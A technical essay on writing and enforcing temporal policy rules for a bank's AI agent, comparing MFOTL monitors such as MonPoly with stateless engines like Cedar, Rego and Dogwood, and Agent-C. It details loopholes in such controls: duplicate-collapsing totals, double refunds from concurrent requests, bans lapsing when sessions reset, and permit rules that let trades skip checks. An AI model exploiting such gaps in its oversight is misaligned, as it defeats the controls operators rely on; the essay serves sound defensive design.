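"Once[0, 900] verified" is true if a verification took place between 0 and 900 seconds ago. The closing square bracket means that the window includes a verification exactly 900 seconds old, while [0, 900) would exclude it. *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017), which describes a program that checks event logs against temporal formulas, is inconsistent about this in its main example. The formula has the window [0, 30), but the file given to the program has [0, 30], so only the file's window includes a withdrawal exactly 30 days old.

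A window also depends on what the timestamps mean, which systems often leave unspecified. In *SoK*, a survey of temporal reasoning in intrusion detection, Heinzl and Nissl (2026) distinguish the time a sensor reports for an event from the time the record reached the system that analyses it. They add that if two clocks may be wrong, timestamps alone prove which event came first only if they differ by more than the two possible errors combined. For example, if the identity service's clock and the payment gateway's clock may each be two seconds off, a verification stamped three seconds before a transfer may have happened after it. The bank can avoid this by having the gateway stamp every event with its own clock.

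### Matching the account

The formula still permits a transfer from one customer's account after a verification for another's. Copying the rule for each account, with separate labels such as `verified_4410` and `transfer_4410`, prevents this only for the accounts the formula names, and a formula of finite length can name only finitely many. It cannot distinguish between two accounts x and y that it does not name, so if it permits a transfer from x after a verification of x, it also permits that transfer after a verification of y.

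Any real bank has a finite number of accounts, so the copies would work, but the bank would have to add one whenever somebody opened an account. *Monitoring of temporal first-order properties with aggregations* (Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues, 2015) makes the general point that no translation into a logic of fixed labels is possible if variables range over an infinite set of values.

Data tests add expressive power to LTLf only if they can compare data from different events. *Linear Temporal Logic Modulo Theories over Finite Traces* proves this for a logic whose formulas can test, for example, whether an amount is above 500. If every test concerns a single position, a label can replace each test, so the logic is no more expressive than LTLf. If a formula can also compare a value with the value at the next position, the logic can define sets of traces that LTLf cannot.

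*Metric first-order temporal logic* (MFOTL) adds variables for data values, along with the quantifiers "for all" (∀) and "there exists" (∃). Events become predicates with arguments. Let verified(a) be a successful identity check for account a, and transfer(a, d, m) a request to move m dollars from a to destination d. The full VERIFICATION RULE is

always ∀a, d, m. (transfer(a, d, m) → once[0, 900] verified(a))

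The meaning of a formula now depends on the position i and on a *valuation* v, which gives each variable a value. A predicate such as verified(a) is true at i under v if the event at i is a verification of the account that v assigns to a. ∃x φ is true if φ is true for at least one value of x. For "since" with an interval I, where tᵢ is the timestamp at position i, the complete definition is

v, i ⊨ φ since_I ψ ⇔ there is a j ≤ i such that tᵢ − tⱼ ∈ I, v, j ⊨ ψ, and v, k ⊨ φ for every k with j < k ≤ i.

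The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies". The valuation v is the same at i, j and every position between them, so if the transfer at position i sets a to 4410, the verification at position j must also be for 4410.

Researchers applied these logics to laws and company procedures long before applying them to AI agents. Basin and colleagues name the US health-privacy law HIPAA as an example of the kind of regulation that suits first-order temporal logics. *Early Verification of Legal Compliance via Bounded Satisfiability Checking* (2022) illustrates MFOTL with a program that collects a piece of data and reads it 361 hours later. *Conformance Checking Based on Multi-Perspective Declarative Process Models* (2015) uses MFOTL on finite traces to check business processes.

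### The VERIFICATION RULE on five events

The following trace comes from a customer with two accounts. It leaves out events that the rule does not mention.

| Position | Time | Seconds | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:00:00 | 0 | verified(4410) |
| 2 | 10:10:00 | 600 | transfer(4410, 7731, 200) |
| 3 | 10:14:00 | 840 | verified(5582) |
| 4 | 10:17:00 | 1020 | transfer(4410, 7731, 300) |
| 5 | 10:19:00 | 1140 | transfer(5582, 7731, 150) |

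At positions 1 and 3 there is no transfer, so the implication is true whatever the history.

At position 2, the transfer sets a = 4410. "Once[0, 900] verified(a)" is short for "true since[0, 900] verified(a)", so the condition on the positions in between always holds, and the formula only requires a position j with a verification of a that is at most 900 seconds old. Position 1 has a verification of 4410 that is 600 − 0 = 600 seconds old, so the rule permits the transfer.

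At position 4, a is again 4410, and there are two earlier verifications to check. The one at position 1 is for account 4410 but is 1,020 seconds old, so it has expired. The one at position 3 is only 180 seconds old but is for account 5582. No j meets both conditions, so the transfer breaks the rule.

At position 5, a = 5582. The verification at position 3 is for that account and is 300 seconds old, so the rule permits the transfer.

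Checking position 4 requires both the window and the variable. Without the window, the old verification of 4410 would be enough, and without the variable, the recent verification of 5582 would be enough.

### Totals

MFOTL can express the limit of three refund attempts per account in an hour. A formula can forbid four different positions in the last hour that each have a refund attempt on the same account. But the formula gets longer as the limit rises, so a limit of 200 would be impractical.

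The transfer limit of $5,000 an hour is harder to express because the number of transfers needed to exceed it varies. Two large transfers can be enough, or it can take 5,001 transfers of a dollar each. If amounts are in whole dollars and the logic includes ordinary addition, an enormous formula with variables for up to 5,001 transfers would work in principle. That method fails for a rule that compares two totals, such as "refunds must never exceed the payments received", because the number of events to add up has no upper limit.

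Basin and colleagues therefore added *aggregation* operators to MFOTL, modelled on those in the database language SQL. They include sum, count, minimum, maximum and average. The transfer limit becomes

always ∀a, s. ([SUM m. once[0, 3600] (transfer(a, d, m) ∧ tp(k))](s; a) → s ≤ 5000)

The part before the arrow is true if s is the total of the amounts m over all transfers from account a in the last hour. The a after the semicolon means that each account has its own total. To compute the total, one takes every combination of d, m and k that makes the inner formula true for account a and adds up the values of m.

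The predicate tp(k) is true only if k is the number of the current position. The limit does not work without it, because MFOTL collects combinations in a set, which drops duplicates, as in Rego. Suppose the agent twice transfers $3,000 from 4410 to 7731, twenty minutes apart. Without tp(k), both transfers produce the combination (7731, 3000), so the total is $3,000 and the agent stays within the limit. With tp(k), the position numbers make the combinations different and the total is $6,000.

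When a formula groups by account, an account with no matching events has no total, rather than a total of zero. Suppose the bank wants a lower limit for the first transfer from an account, and writes the condition as "the count of earlier transfers from a is 0". That condition is never true, so the lower limit never applies. The condition "no earlier transfer from a" works, and it needs only negation and "once".

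### Chains of transfers

Suppose the bank also wants to block transfers from any account that has received money from a known fraudster, whether directly or through other accounts. A formula can describe money that passed through one intermediary, and a longer formula can describe money that passed through two. But each formula covers chains only up to a fixed length, so the fraudster can evade it by using a longer chain.

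It is well known that first-order logic cannot define connections through chains of any length, even in finite databases. For MFOTL the corresponding claim is a conjecture, which Zingg, Krstić and colleagues, in *Verified First-Order Monitoring with Recursive Rules*, put forward without proof. They extend the logic with recursive definitions, in which a predicate may refer to its own earlier values. In this style, the bank could define a tainted account as follows, where paid(x, y) is a completed transfer from x to y:

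tainted(y) := flagged(y) ∨ previous tainted(y) ∨ ∃x (paid(x, y) ∧ previous tainted(x))

An account is tainted if the bank flags it now, if it was tainted before, or if it has just received money from an account that was tainted before. Position 1 has no earlier position, so only the flag counts there. Each later position uses the result from the position before it. Zingg and colleagues allow recursion only through strictly earlier positions, so every definition has exactly one meaning.

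Zingg and colleagues show that the extension can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by carrying out one step at each position. Evaluation at any single position still always finishes. *An extension of first-order LTL with rules with application to runtime verification* also adds rules to a first-order temporal logic, to fill a gap in its expressive power similar to the one in propositional LTL. The bank's six rules involve no chains, so ordinary MFOTL with aggregation can express them all.

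### Which formulas a monitor can evaluate

MonPoly looks for violations, so it evaluates the negation of a rule. For the VERIFICATION RULE, it would look for values of a, d and m that satisfy

transfer(a, d, m) ∧ ¬once[0, 900] verified(a)

It works from the smallest parts of the formula upwards and stores the answers to each part in a table. When it reaches position 4 of the five-event trace, it does the following:

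1. It makes a table of the transfers at this position, which has one row: (4410, 7731, 300).
2. It looks up the stored verifications, which are 4410 at second 0 and 5582 at second 840. It deletes the older one, because that is now more than 900 seconds old and can never count again. The accounts with a valid verification are therefore just 5582.
3. It removes from the transfer table every row whose account has a valid verification. The row for 4410 remains, so MonPoly reports it as a violation.

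At position 5, the transfer table has a row for 5582. Step 3 removes it, so there is nothing to report.

This method works only if every table is finite. "¬verified(a)" by itself is true of every possible account number except a few, so its table would have infinitely many rows. In the formula above, the transfer supplies a value for a, so MonPoly only has to check that value. MonPoly accepts a negated part if another part of the formula supplies values for all its variables, and it checks this before monitoring starts.

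Sometimes a formula needs rewriting to pass the check. In an example from Basin and colleagues, a manager must approve every published report within six days. The obvious way to search for violations is

publish(r) ∧ ¬eventually[0, 6] approve(m, r)

This looks for a report r and a manager m who did not approve it. Infinitely many values of m qualify, even if a real manager approved the report on the first day. The correct version asks whether nobody approved the report:

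publish(r) ∧ ¬eventually[0, 6] ∃m approve(m, r)

MonPoly cannot make this change itself, so the policy writer has to. The monitor DejaVu avoids the restriction by representing infinite tables compactly, but it handles only past-time formulas. The original algorithm, in *Runtime Monitoring of Metric First-order Temporal Properties* (Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues, 2008), could also handle infinite tables by storing them as automata, but this slows monitoring considerably.

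MonPoly also requires every operator that looks ahead to have a time limit. It accepts "eventually[0, 6]" but not plain "eventually", because without a limit it could wait forever for an event that never comes. The bank's NOTICE RULE has a limit of 24 hours, so MonPoly can check the rule, but it may have to wait until the 24 hours are over to report a violation. By default, MonPoly assumes that nothing else will happen after the end of a log file, though an option turns this assumption off. With the default, it would report a missing notice in the sample trace from the first section, which ends at 10:20 on the day of the dispute, although the agent had until 10:03 the next day to send one.

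One might want a monitor to raise the alarm even earlier, as soon as a violation becomes unavoidable. This is possible for propositional LTL, though it takes a lot of computation. *From propositional to first-order monitoring* (Bauer, Küster and Vegliach, 2013) proves that no algorithm can do it in every case for the paper's first-order version of LTL. An engine that checks past-time rules does not need to predict violations, because the record at the time of a request already determines whether the request is allowed.

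Variables also increase the memory a monitor needs. One bit is enough for "once verified", but for "once verified(a)" the monitor has to store every account that has ever passed a check. With a time window, it can delete accounts whose checks have expired. Bauer and colleagues show that for some formulas, any monitor needs memory that grows with the trace.

Monitors have handled very large logs in practice. In a study with Google, MonPoly's developers checked more than 26 billion events from a two-year period by splitting the log into slices and checking each one separately. A single session of the bank's agent produces far fewer events.

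An agent's tool calls usually arrive as JSON, with records nested inside records, but MonPoly originally accepted only flat lists of values. In *Metric First-order Temporal Logic with Complex Data Types*, Lima Graf, Krstić and Schneider later extended MonPoly to read JSON directly. In one of their examples, which closely resembles the VERIFICATION RULE, a client may open a secure web page only with a session from a login less than 600 seconds earlier. In their sample log, a client logs in at second 113, so its visit at second 115 is allowed but its visit at second 800 is not.

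VeriMon, the monitor that Zingg and colleagues extended, comes with a computer-checked proof that it evaluates formulas correctly. Heinzl and Nissl caution that such a proof does not show that the record is true. If the identity service reports a successful check that never took place, VeriMon will not flag the transfer that follows.

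## Giving a stateless language the history as data

Cedar could enforce the VERIFICATION RULE once the host program put the number of seconds since the last identity check in the context. If this works for every rule about the past, the bank doesn't need a temporal language. It can keep Cedar or Rego, along with their tools, and have the host program supply the facts about earlier events that the rules depend on.

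Developers already build systems this way. *OpenKedge* (2026) describes a system in which agents propose changes to shared records and Cedar approves or rejects them. The host puts the time since the owner's last update in the context. One rule forbids an agent with a trust score below 0.8 from changing a record that a person has changed in the past hour. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) uses language models to write Cedar rules for an agent that handles medical records. The rules include an allergy check before a medication order and a limit of one patient per session. Cedar can decide these only if the host supplies facts about earlier calls.

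Giving a stateless language the history as data works for every rule that depends only on past events, provided a program can compute the answer from the record. Whether this makes temporal languages unnecessary depends on how much work the host program still has to do.

### Updating a summary after each event

The host can often send a summary of the trace with each request instead of the whole trace. For past-time formulas without variables or time windows, the host can store one bit for each temporal operator and update it whenever an event arrives, as a monitor does. For example, "once p" is true now if p is true now or the stored bit for "once p" is true. If one operator is inside another, the host updates the inner one first. The policy can test these bits like any other fact in the context. For the OUTSIDE-EMAIL RULE, one bit that becomes true when the agent opens a fraud file is enough.

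With a time window, the host has to store a time instead of a bit. For "once[0, 900] verified", it stores the time of the latest verification, because if that one is too old, all earlier ones are too. For a deadline, the host stores the earliest relevant time instead. *Policy Change for Treelike Monitors* (Hublet, Nevatia and Schneider, 2026) discusses a rule that a system must notify users within 30 days of processing their data. A monitor for this rule stores the time of the earliest processing event since the last notice, because its deadline comes first. Later processing events leave the stored time unchanged, and a notice clears it.

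When a rule has variables, the host has to store a table, as MonPoly does. For the VERIFICATION RULE, the table has one row per account, which holds the time of that account's latest successful check.

### The VERIFICATION RULE in Cedar and in Rego

The host can send Cedar the accounts in the table as a set:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"transfer", resource)
unless { context has verified_accounts
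         && context.input has account
         && context.verified_accounts.contains(context.input.account) };
```

Together with a rule that permits transfers in general, this gives the right answers on the five-event trace from the previous section. At second 1,020 the set contains only 5582, so the engine refuses the transfer from 4410. At second 1,140 the engine permits the transfer from 5582.

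The 15-minute limit does not appear in this policy. Cedar has no loops, so it cannot search a table for rows less than 15 minutes old. The host has to delete the expired rows before each decision. An auditor who read only the Cedar policy would not learn how long a verification lasts.

Rego can search, so the host can give it the whole trace and leave the rest to the policy:

```
package bank

default allow := false

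allow if {
    input.tool == "transfer"
    some e in input.history
    e.tool == "verify_identity"
    e.kind == "response"
    e.output.verified == true
    e.args.account == input.args.account
    input.time - e.time <= 900
}
```

The rule allows a transfer if at least one event e in the history meets all the conditions. The policy now includes both the time limit and the matching of accounts. A policy writer can express "since" by using `every` to add a condition on all events after e.

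With the whole trace as input, Rego can express rules that some temporal logics cannot. It can test whether the number of refunds is even, which LTLf cannot do. It can also use `graph.reachable` to follow money through a chain of transfers of any length, which MFOTL probably cannot do without recursive definitions.

A host that keeps a summary can also follow chains. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that monitors the commands an agent runs in a terminal. The program stores a sensitivity label for each file, and when the agent copies a file, the copy gets the original's label. A single rule against uploading sensitive files therefore also covers copies of copies. The paper contrasts this with monitors, including Amazon's, that keep only a history of events and whose policies have to reconstruct such a flow over a fixed number of steps.

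Sending the whole trace slows evaluation. If the engine searches all earlier events at every step, a session of 1,000 events requires about 500,000 comparisons for this rule alone. Keeping a summary requires only 1,000 small updates.

### The work left to the host program

A stateless policy that receives only the request still cannot express the VERIFICATION RULE. The construction gives the policy the history as well, and the program that prepares this history does the part of the job that the policy could not do. *Agent Control Protocol* (2026) divides such a system into a stateless decision, a store of past state, and a contract that specifies how the state changes from one request to the next. It notes that engines such as Cedar and Open Policy Agent define only the decision.

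A mistake in the updating code can therefore defeat a correct policy. Suppose the code adds an account to the table when the agent *requests* an identity check, instead of when the check succeeds. A caller who fails the check can then move money, even though the Cedar rule is unchanged and still passes every solver check.

Which events should change the state depends on the policy. Sistla and colleagues have a machine-checked proof that in their system a refused action leaves the state unchanged. This is sensible for tracking files, because a refused copy spreads no data. But it would be wrong for the bank's refund limit, which counts refused attempts. The code that updates the state therefore has to include the bank's rule that refused attempts count.

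One way to reduce the risk is to write a single program that evaluates any temporal formula, and prove it correct. *LEANGUARD* (2026) does this for a policy language with temporal operators, using Lean, a programming language that can check proofs. It orders the history from newest event to oldest, so "once" in the past becomes "eventually" in ordinary linear temporal logic. The proof shows that the evaluator gives the answer the logic defines for every possible history. It also covers the complete decision to admit a call, including refusal when an error occurs. Lean checks the proofs when the policy is built, so they add no work to individual tool calls.

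A proof of this kind assumes that the history is complete when the engine decides. Suppose two requests to refund the same approved charge arrive together. If the host reads the summary for both before updating it for either, the engine finds an unused approval each time, and the bank pays twice. The host should therefore read the summary, get the engine's decision and update the summary in one atomic step, which no other request can interrupt.

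According to AWS, Amazon's gateway handles at most one authorization request per session at a time. This does not fully enforce the APPROVAL RULE, because only a *successful* refund uses up an approval, and the gateway may decide on a second refund while the first is still running. AWS advises developers to wait for the response to one action before requesting another that depends on it. An agent might not wait, so a careful host would reserve the approval when it permits a refund and release it if the refund fails.

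### Dogwood as a working example

Dogwood applies the same construction but spares the bank from writing the updating code. Every Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy. In addition, a Dogwood rule can have a block marked `temporal`, with conditions on earlier events. Suppose the bank wants the agent to send dispute notices only about disputes that it filed in the last hour:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"notify_customer", resource)
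when temporal {
    formerly within 1h Action::"file_dispute"::response{
        eventResource: resource,
        output.case_number: context.input.case_number
    }
};
```

`formerly within 1h` corresponds to "once" with a one-hour window. The curly brackets contain conditions on the earlier event. The last condition is a *correlation*, which requires a value in an earlier event to equal a value in the current request. Here, the case number that `file_dispute` returned must equal the one in the notice. AWS requires the `eventResource` line in every such condition so that it matches events for the same gateway.

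The meaning of the temporal block comes from a subset of MFOTL. But the Cedar engine does not evaluate that logic. According to InfoQ, Dogwood translates each temporal condition into a field of the Cedar context, and its interpreter fills in the field from the event history before Cedar decides. If the field had the name `dispute_filed_recently`, Cedar would in effect evaluate this rule:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"notify_customer", resource)
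when { context.dispute_filed_recently };
```

Dogwood is therefore good evidence that the objection is right about what a stateless engine can enforce. It also shows what a temporal language adds. The policy contains the one-hour limit and the requirement that the case numbers match, so an auditor can read both there, and the same interpreter handles every rule. With handwritten updating code, the bank would have to write and test new code for each new kind of rule.

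InfoQ reports that Dogwood's open-source interpreter is for exploring and testing the language, not for production. A bank that wants to run Dogwood outside Amazon's service must provide durable storage, trustworthy timestamps and a way to authenticate events, and must keep each customer organisation's history separate.

Amazon's service enforces less than the language can express. AWS allows 25 temporal policies per engine, three temporal operators per policy and a maximum window of 24 hours. The first two limits are high enough for a small set of rules like the bank's, but the 24-hour window is too short for the OUTSIDE-EMAIL RULE, which has no expiry. If the agent opened a fraud file on Monday and the same session was still active on Wednesday, the service would have deleted the event, and the ban on outside emails would have lapsed.

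Deleting old events limits the work for each decision. InfoQ notes that the time to evaluate a temporal condition can depend on the length of the event log. The 24-hour limit restricts the age of events but not their number, so a very busy session could still slow down. AWS publishes the evaluation time of temporal policies as a metric, which lets an operator notice the slowdown.

### Changing the rules during a session

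A summary contains only what the current rules need. This causes trouble when the bank changes a rule while sessions are open.

Suppose that at 10:30 the bank shortens the life of a verification from 15 minutes to 5. The table holds every verification from the last 15 minutes, so the host can apply the new limit immediately. Now suppose the bank extends the limit to 30 minutes instead. A customer who passed the check at 10:10 should be able to make a transfer at 10:35, but the host deleted that verification at 10:25, so the engine refuses the transfer. The problem ends at 10:45, because from then on any verification less than 30 minutes old took place after 10:15, so the host still had it when the limit changed and has kept it since.

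Adding a prohibition is more dangerous. If the bank introduces the OUTSIDE-EMAIL RULE at 10:30, and no earlier rule mentioned fraud files, the summary does not show that the agent opened one at 10:20, so the engine will permit an outside email at 10:40.

Hublet and colleagues study this problem for past-time formulas with time windows but without variables. They count a policy change as possible if the monitor, using only its stored state, can switch and then give the same verdicts as if it had checked the new policy from the beginning. In their example, the monitor can always shorten the 30-day deadline for notices to 15 days. But a monitor for a policy that accepts every trace need not store anything, so it cannot switch to any policy that depends on the past.

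They prove that an algorithm can decide, for any two such policies, whether the change is possible. Without time windows, the problem is PSPACE-complete, so polynomial memory is enough, but known methods may take exponential time. With windows and times in whole units, it is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory may also grow exponentially with the size of the formula. With real-valued times, the problem is still decidable, but the time needed can grow faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. These are worst cases, and the bank's rules are short. However, the results do not cover the bank's table of accounts, which needs variables.

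AWS avoids the question by ending the sessions. After someone adds or updates a temporal policy, the next request in an existing session fails with an error, and the caller has to start a new session with an empty history. AWS says this is because the old history may not match the new rules and its events may lack fields that the new rules use. Since the service stores events and not just a summary, it could probably carry many sessions over safely, but it would need a way to tell which ones.

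The effect of an empty history depends on the rule. Under the VERIFICATION RULE, the customer has to pass another identity check, which is a nuisance but safe. Under the OUTSIDE-EMAIL RULE, the agent can email people outside the bank again, because the new session has no record of the fraud file. The hourly limits also restart from zero. If the bank relies on such rules, it should update its policies when no sensitive session is open, or store the facts it must not lose in its own database and supply them as ordinary Cedar context.

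*Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026) proposes the opposite treatment. When the policy changes, the system updates the permissions, the policy version and the time, but keeps the entire history of admitted actions and checks each proposed action together with it. A new prohibition therefore applies to what the agent did before the change. But the system has to store the full history and search it at every step, and somebody has to make sure that old events still make sense under the new rules, for instance after a tool is renamed.

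### What a solver can still prove

For ordinary Cedar policies, a solver can always determine whether the rules would allow some request. If the context contains a summary of the past, the solver still reaches an answer, but it treats the summary as data that can take any value.

Suppose the summary has two fields, the number of successful verifications so far and the number of seconds since the last one. The bank asks whether the agent could ever make a transfer without a successful verification. The solver answers yes and gives an example in which the number of verifications is zero and the time since the last one is 298 seconds. No real session could produce this summary, but the solver can't rule it out because the connection between the two fields exists only in the code that updates them.

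Such errors are false alarms. If the solver proves that the rules block a request for *every* possible summary, the proof also covers every summary that a real session can produce. The bank can reduce the false alarms by adding the assumption that a session with no verifications has no "seconds since" field, but then somebody has to check that the updating code omits the field in that case. The solver also cannot check properties of the sequence itself, such as whether one identity check could ever lead to transfers an hour apart, because the Cedar policy does not describe how one summary turns into the next.

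Temporal formulas describe the sequence, but they are harder to analyse. Deciding whether any trace satisfies a formula is PSPACE-complete for LTL and LTLf, and undecidable for full MFOTL. It is undecidable for MFOTL because a trace can encode any finite database, with one row per event, and "once" can check whether a given row has appeared. For example, to find out whether some database has employees and branches related in a certain way, one can replace each condition `works_at(e, b)` with `once works_at(e, b)` and check whether some trace satisfies the result. An algorithm for MFOTL would therefore also decide whether some finite database satisfies a given first-order formula, which Trakhtenbrot proved no algorithm can do in every case.

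Dogwood uses only a subset of MFOTL, so this argument does not show that its policies are impossible to analyse. But Cedar's analysis tools do not support temporal conditions. InfoQ reports that AWS therefore made Dogwood a separate language, so that policies written in plain Cedar keep their guarantees.

Some analysis should still be possible. Each temporal condition becomes a field in the Cedar context, so a solver could treat the field as an unknown that is either true or false. It could then prove, for example, that the policy permits no refund above $2,500, whatever the history.

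Even this rough check would catch a serious mistake in AWS's walkthrough of temporal policies for a private-banking agent. The controls include a recent market price before every trade, a $60,000 limit on the session's total, and an adviser's approval for trades above $25,000. AWS writes each as a separate `permit` rule and says a request goes ahead if all the policies permit it. But Dogwood combines rules as Cedar does, so one applicable permit is enough. The approval rule permits any trade below $25,000, so a $15,000 trade is allowed without any market price. A solver that treated "recent price" as an unknown would find this case, which is not a false alarm because it can happen in a session with no earlier events. Writing the controls as `forbid` rules would fix the problem.

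AWS is adding more analysis to its agent tools with Greenlight, a service that was in preview in early December 2026. Greenlight uses automated reasoning to find rules that conflict and routes to resources the agent should not reach. It also shows which recorded tool calls a proposed change would block, according to *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026). Pogorelec does not mention any analysis of temporal conditions. Replaying recorded calls could also help test temporal rules, but only on the recorded sequences.

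Proving properties of the policy and the updating code together is possible but takes more work. Sistla and colleagues write both in Lean, so a policy author can state a property of whole sequences, such as "no network access after reading a sensitive file", and prove that the policy guarantees it. Lean checks such proofs reliably but does not always find them without help, whereas Cedar's solver works automatically. NVIDIA gave the ability to compare policies automatically as one reason for adopting Cedar in OpenShell, its software for isolating agents. *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) lists temporal policies among the features still to come.

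## Rules that one action must come before another

The VERIFICATION RULE is a *prerequisite rule*, which permits one action only if another came first. In temporal logic, such a rule has the form

always (B → once A)

where B is a request for the later action and A describes the earlier event. The hard part is A, because an instruction such as "verify the customer first" does not say what counts as a verification.

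### Four versions of "verify first"

Let asked(b) be a request to check the caller's identity for account b, and let verified(b) be a check that came back positive. For a transfer from account a, the bank could mean any of these conditions:

| Version | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted | once ∃b asked(b) | the agent asked for a check |
| Passed | once ∃b verified(b) | a check came back positive |
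| Same account | once verified(a) | a check of this account came back positive |
| Recent | once[0, 900] verified(a) | it did so in the last 15 minutes |

Each version is stricter than the one above it, and the last is the bank's actual rule. *CCTU* (2026), a benchmark for tool use under constraints, has ordering rules of the loosest kind, which require one tool to be called before another but don't require their data to be connected.

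In the following session, each of the three looser versions permits a transfer that it should refuse.

| Time | Event | Attempted | Passed | Same account | Recent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | identity check for 4410: no | | | | |
| 10:01 | transfer from 4410 | permit | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| 10:04 | identity check for 5582: yes | | | | |
| 10:05 | transfer from 4410 | permit | permit | refuse | refuse |
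| 10:08 | identity check for 4410: yes | | | | |
| 10:30 | transfer from 4410 | permit | permit | permit | refuse |

At 10:01 the caller has just failed the check. By 10:05 the caller has passed a check, but for a different account. By 10:30 the caller has passed the check for the right account, but 22 minutes earlier.

The bank's rule in Dogwood looks like this:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"transfer", resource)
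when temporal {
    formerly within 15m Action::"verify_identity"::response{
        eventResource: resource,
        input.account: context.input.account,
        output.verified: true
    }
};
```

Small changes produce the looser versions. Without the `input.account` line, a check of any account satisfies the rule. Without the `output.verified` line, a failed check does too, because a response event records only that the tool ran. AWS includes a similar line, `output.approved: true`, in a rule about share sales. Replacing `::response` with `::request` removes the requirement that the tool answered. The time limit can't be dropped, because Dogwood's event conditions always have a time window, but Amazon's service accepts windows as long as `within 24h`.

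The conditions must also be inside one pair of curly brackets, so that a single event has to meet them all. Suppose a policy instead had two `formerly` conditions, one for a check of the right account in the last 24 hours and one for a check of any account in the last 15 minutes. An old check of account 4410 and a recent check of account 5582 would together permit a transfer from 4410.

A rule can also check the current request against an earlier tool's *output*. In an example from AWS, the agent may transfer money only to an account that a balance lookup returned in the past hour. This stops the agent from sending money to an account number it made up.

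LTLf has no variables for matching accounts. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) works around this by running a separate copy of each formula for every object that appears in a session. In its travel-booking example, the agent must check the distance before it books anything, and a check for Toronto to Chicago does not permit a booking for Toronto to Montreal. The program creates the copies during the session, so nobody has to list the routes beforehand. It also ignores capitalization and surrounding spaces when it compares names, so an agent that writes "Toronto" in the check and "toronto" in the booking does not have to repeat the check.

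### A chain of three steps

Two prerequisite rules can together require three steps in order. AWS gives an example in which the agent must look up an account balance, then the transaction history, and only then transfer money. With times in seconds, the two rules are:

always (history → once[0, 300] balance)

always (transfer → once[0, 300] history)

If the engine permits a transfer, the second rule guarantees an earlier history lookup. The engine must also have permitted that lookup, so the first rule guarantees a still earlier balance lookup, even though neither rule mentions all three steps.

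However, the two five-minute windows can add up to a longer delay. A balance lookup at 10:00, a history lookup at 10:04 and a transfer at 10:08 satisfy both rules, although the balance is eight minutes old at the time of the transfer. The rules also do not require the three calls to concern the same customer. Requiring the accounts to match in each rule fixes this, because the balance lookup and the transfer must then both use the same account as the history lookup.

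A single rule that requires both lookups, joined by "and", before a transfer is looser because it would also accept the history lookup before the balance lookup.

### Agent-C's predicates and its access to tool state

Agent-C, the system that Kamath and colleagues built and tested in December 2025, has a rule language designed around ordering. It has five predicates, where P and P′ are tools and each φ is a condition on the values in a call:

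| Predicate | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Before(P, φ₁, P′, φ₂) | every call to P that meets φ₁ has an earlier call to P′ that meets φ₂ |
| After(P, φ₁, P′, φ₂) | every call to P that meets φ₁ has a later call to P′ that meets φ₂ |
| Seq(P, φ₁, P′, φ₂) | some call to P that meets φ₁ comes before a call to P′ that meets φ₂ |
| Forall(P, φ) | every call to P meets φ |
| Exists(P, φ) | some call to P meets φ |

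Rules can combine these with "and", "or" and "not". If the agent never calls P, the session satisfies Before, which only restricts calls to P, but not Seq, which requires at least one.

The bank's rule, without its time limit, would be:

```
before(
    transfer(account=a, destination=.*, amount=.*), True,
    v:verify_identity(account=b),
    output(v) == "yes" && a == b
)
```

`True` means that the rule covers all transfers, and `.*` stands for any value. Agent-C translates the predicates into first-order logic over positions in the trace. For Before(P, φ₁, P′, φ₂), the translation is

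∀t ( tool(t) = P ∧ φ₁(in(t), state(t)) → ∃t′ ( t′ < t ∧ tool(t′) = P′ ∧ φ₂(in(t), state(t), in(t′), out(t′)) ) )

Here in(t) and out(t) are the arguments and output of the call at position t. state(t) is data that Agent-C reads from the tools' records just before that call, using functions that the tools' developers supply.

Some prerequisites need data from outside the call history because the history doesn't connect the two calls. When an online shop's customer logs in by email, the login tool returns a user ID, but a request for order details contains only an order number. Only the shop's database shows whose order it is. The rule in Agent-C therefore requires the order's owner in the database to match the user ID from the earlier login. Kamath and colleagues assume that no other program changes the database in the meantime.

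### Checking that a compliant continuation exists

Before a call runs, Agent-C adds it to the trace so far and uses an SMT solver to check whether any complete trace could begin this way and still satisfy the rules. The call runs only if the solver finds one. If the solver reaches its two-minute time limit without an answer, the agent has to try something else.

For a Before rule, Agent-C only needs to search the history, because nothing the agent does later can supply a missing earlier call. The search for a continuation matters when rules interact. Suppose one rule requires the agent to close every file it opens, and another forbids it from ever closing the file `/root`. Opening `/root` breaks neither rule immediately, but no continuation can then satisfy both, so Agent-C blocks the call to open it.

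The solver can assume any tool outputs in the rest of the trace. For example, if the agent could close a file only after a supervisor agreed, the solver would let it open the file by assuming that the supervisor would agree. Finding a continuation therefore shows that compliance is possible but doesn't guarantee that the agent can achieve it.

### Joining two Before rules

Kamath and colleagues warn that joining two Before rules can demand more than the policy writer intended. The three-step chain shows the problem. In Agent-C it would be

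Before(transfer, history) ∧ Before(history, balance)

with the conditions left out. This also refuses a history lookup without an earlier balance lookup when the customer only wants to see past transactions and no transfer will follow. (The example in the paper has the tools in the reverse order from its own definition of Before, but the point is the same.) If the balance lookup should matter only for transfers, the rule has to be

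always (transfer → once (history ∧ once balance))

MFOTL can express this because it allows one "once" operator inside another. Agent-C's grammar does not allow a predicate inside another predicate's conditions, so a policy writer cannot translate the formula directly into Agent-C.

For longer sequences, Kamath and colleagues suggest joining Seq predicates, one for each pair of steps. For the chain, this would be

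Seq(balance, history) ∧ Seq(history, transfer) ∧ Seq(balance, transfer)

But an agent that looks up the history, then the balance, makes the transfer and looks up the history again satisfies all three predicates, even though it never performs the three steps in the required order. The formula also requires every session to include a transfer, which a permission should not do.

### No clock and no counter

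Agent-C's full grammar has arithmetic, comparisons and some text operations, but no time windows. Its events have positions and no timestamps, so the language can express the first three versions of the VERIFICATION RULE but not the fourth. As with Cedar, the bank could use code outside the policy to supply the age of the last check, in this case through a state function.

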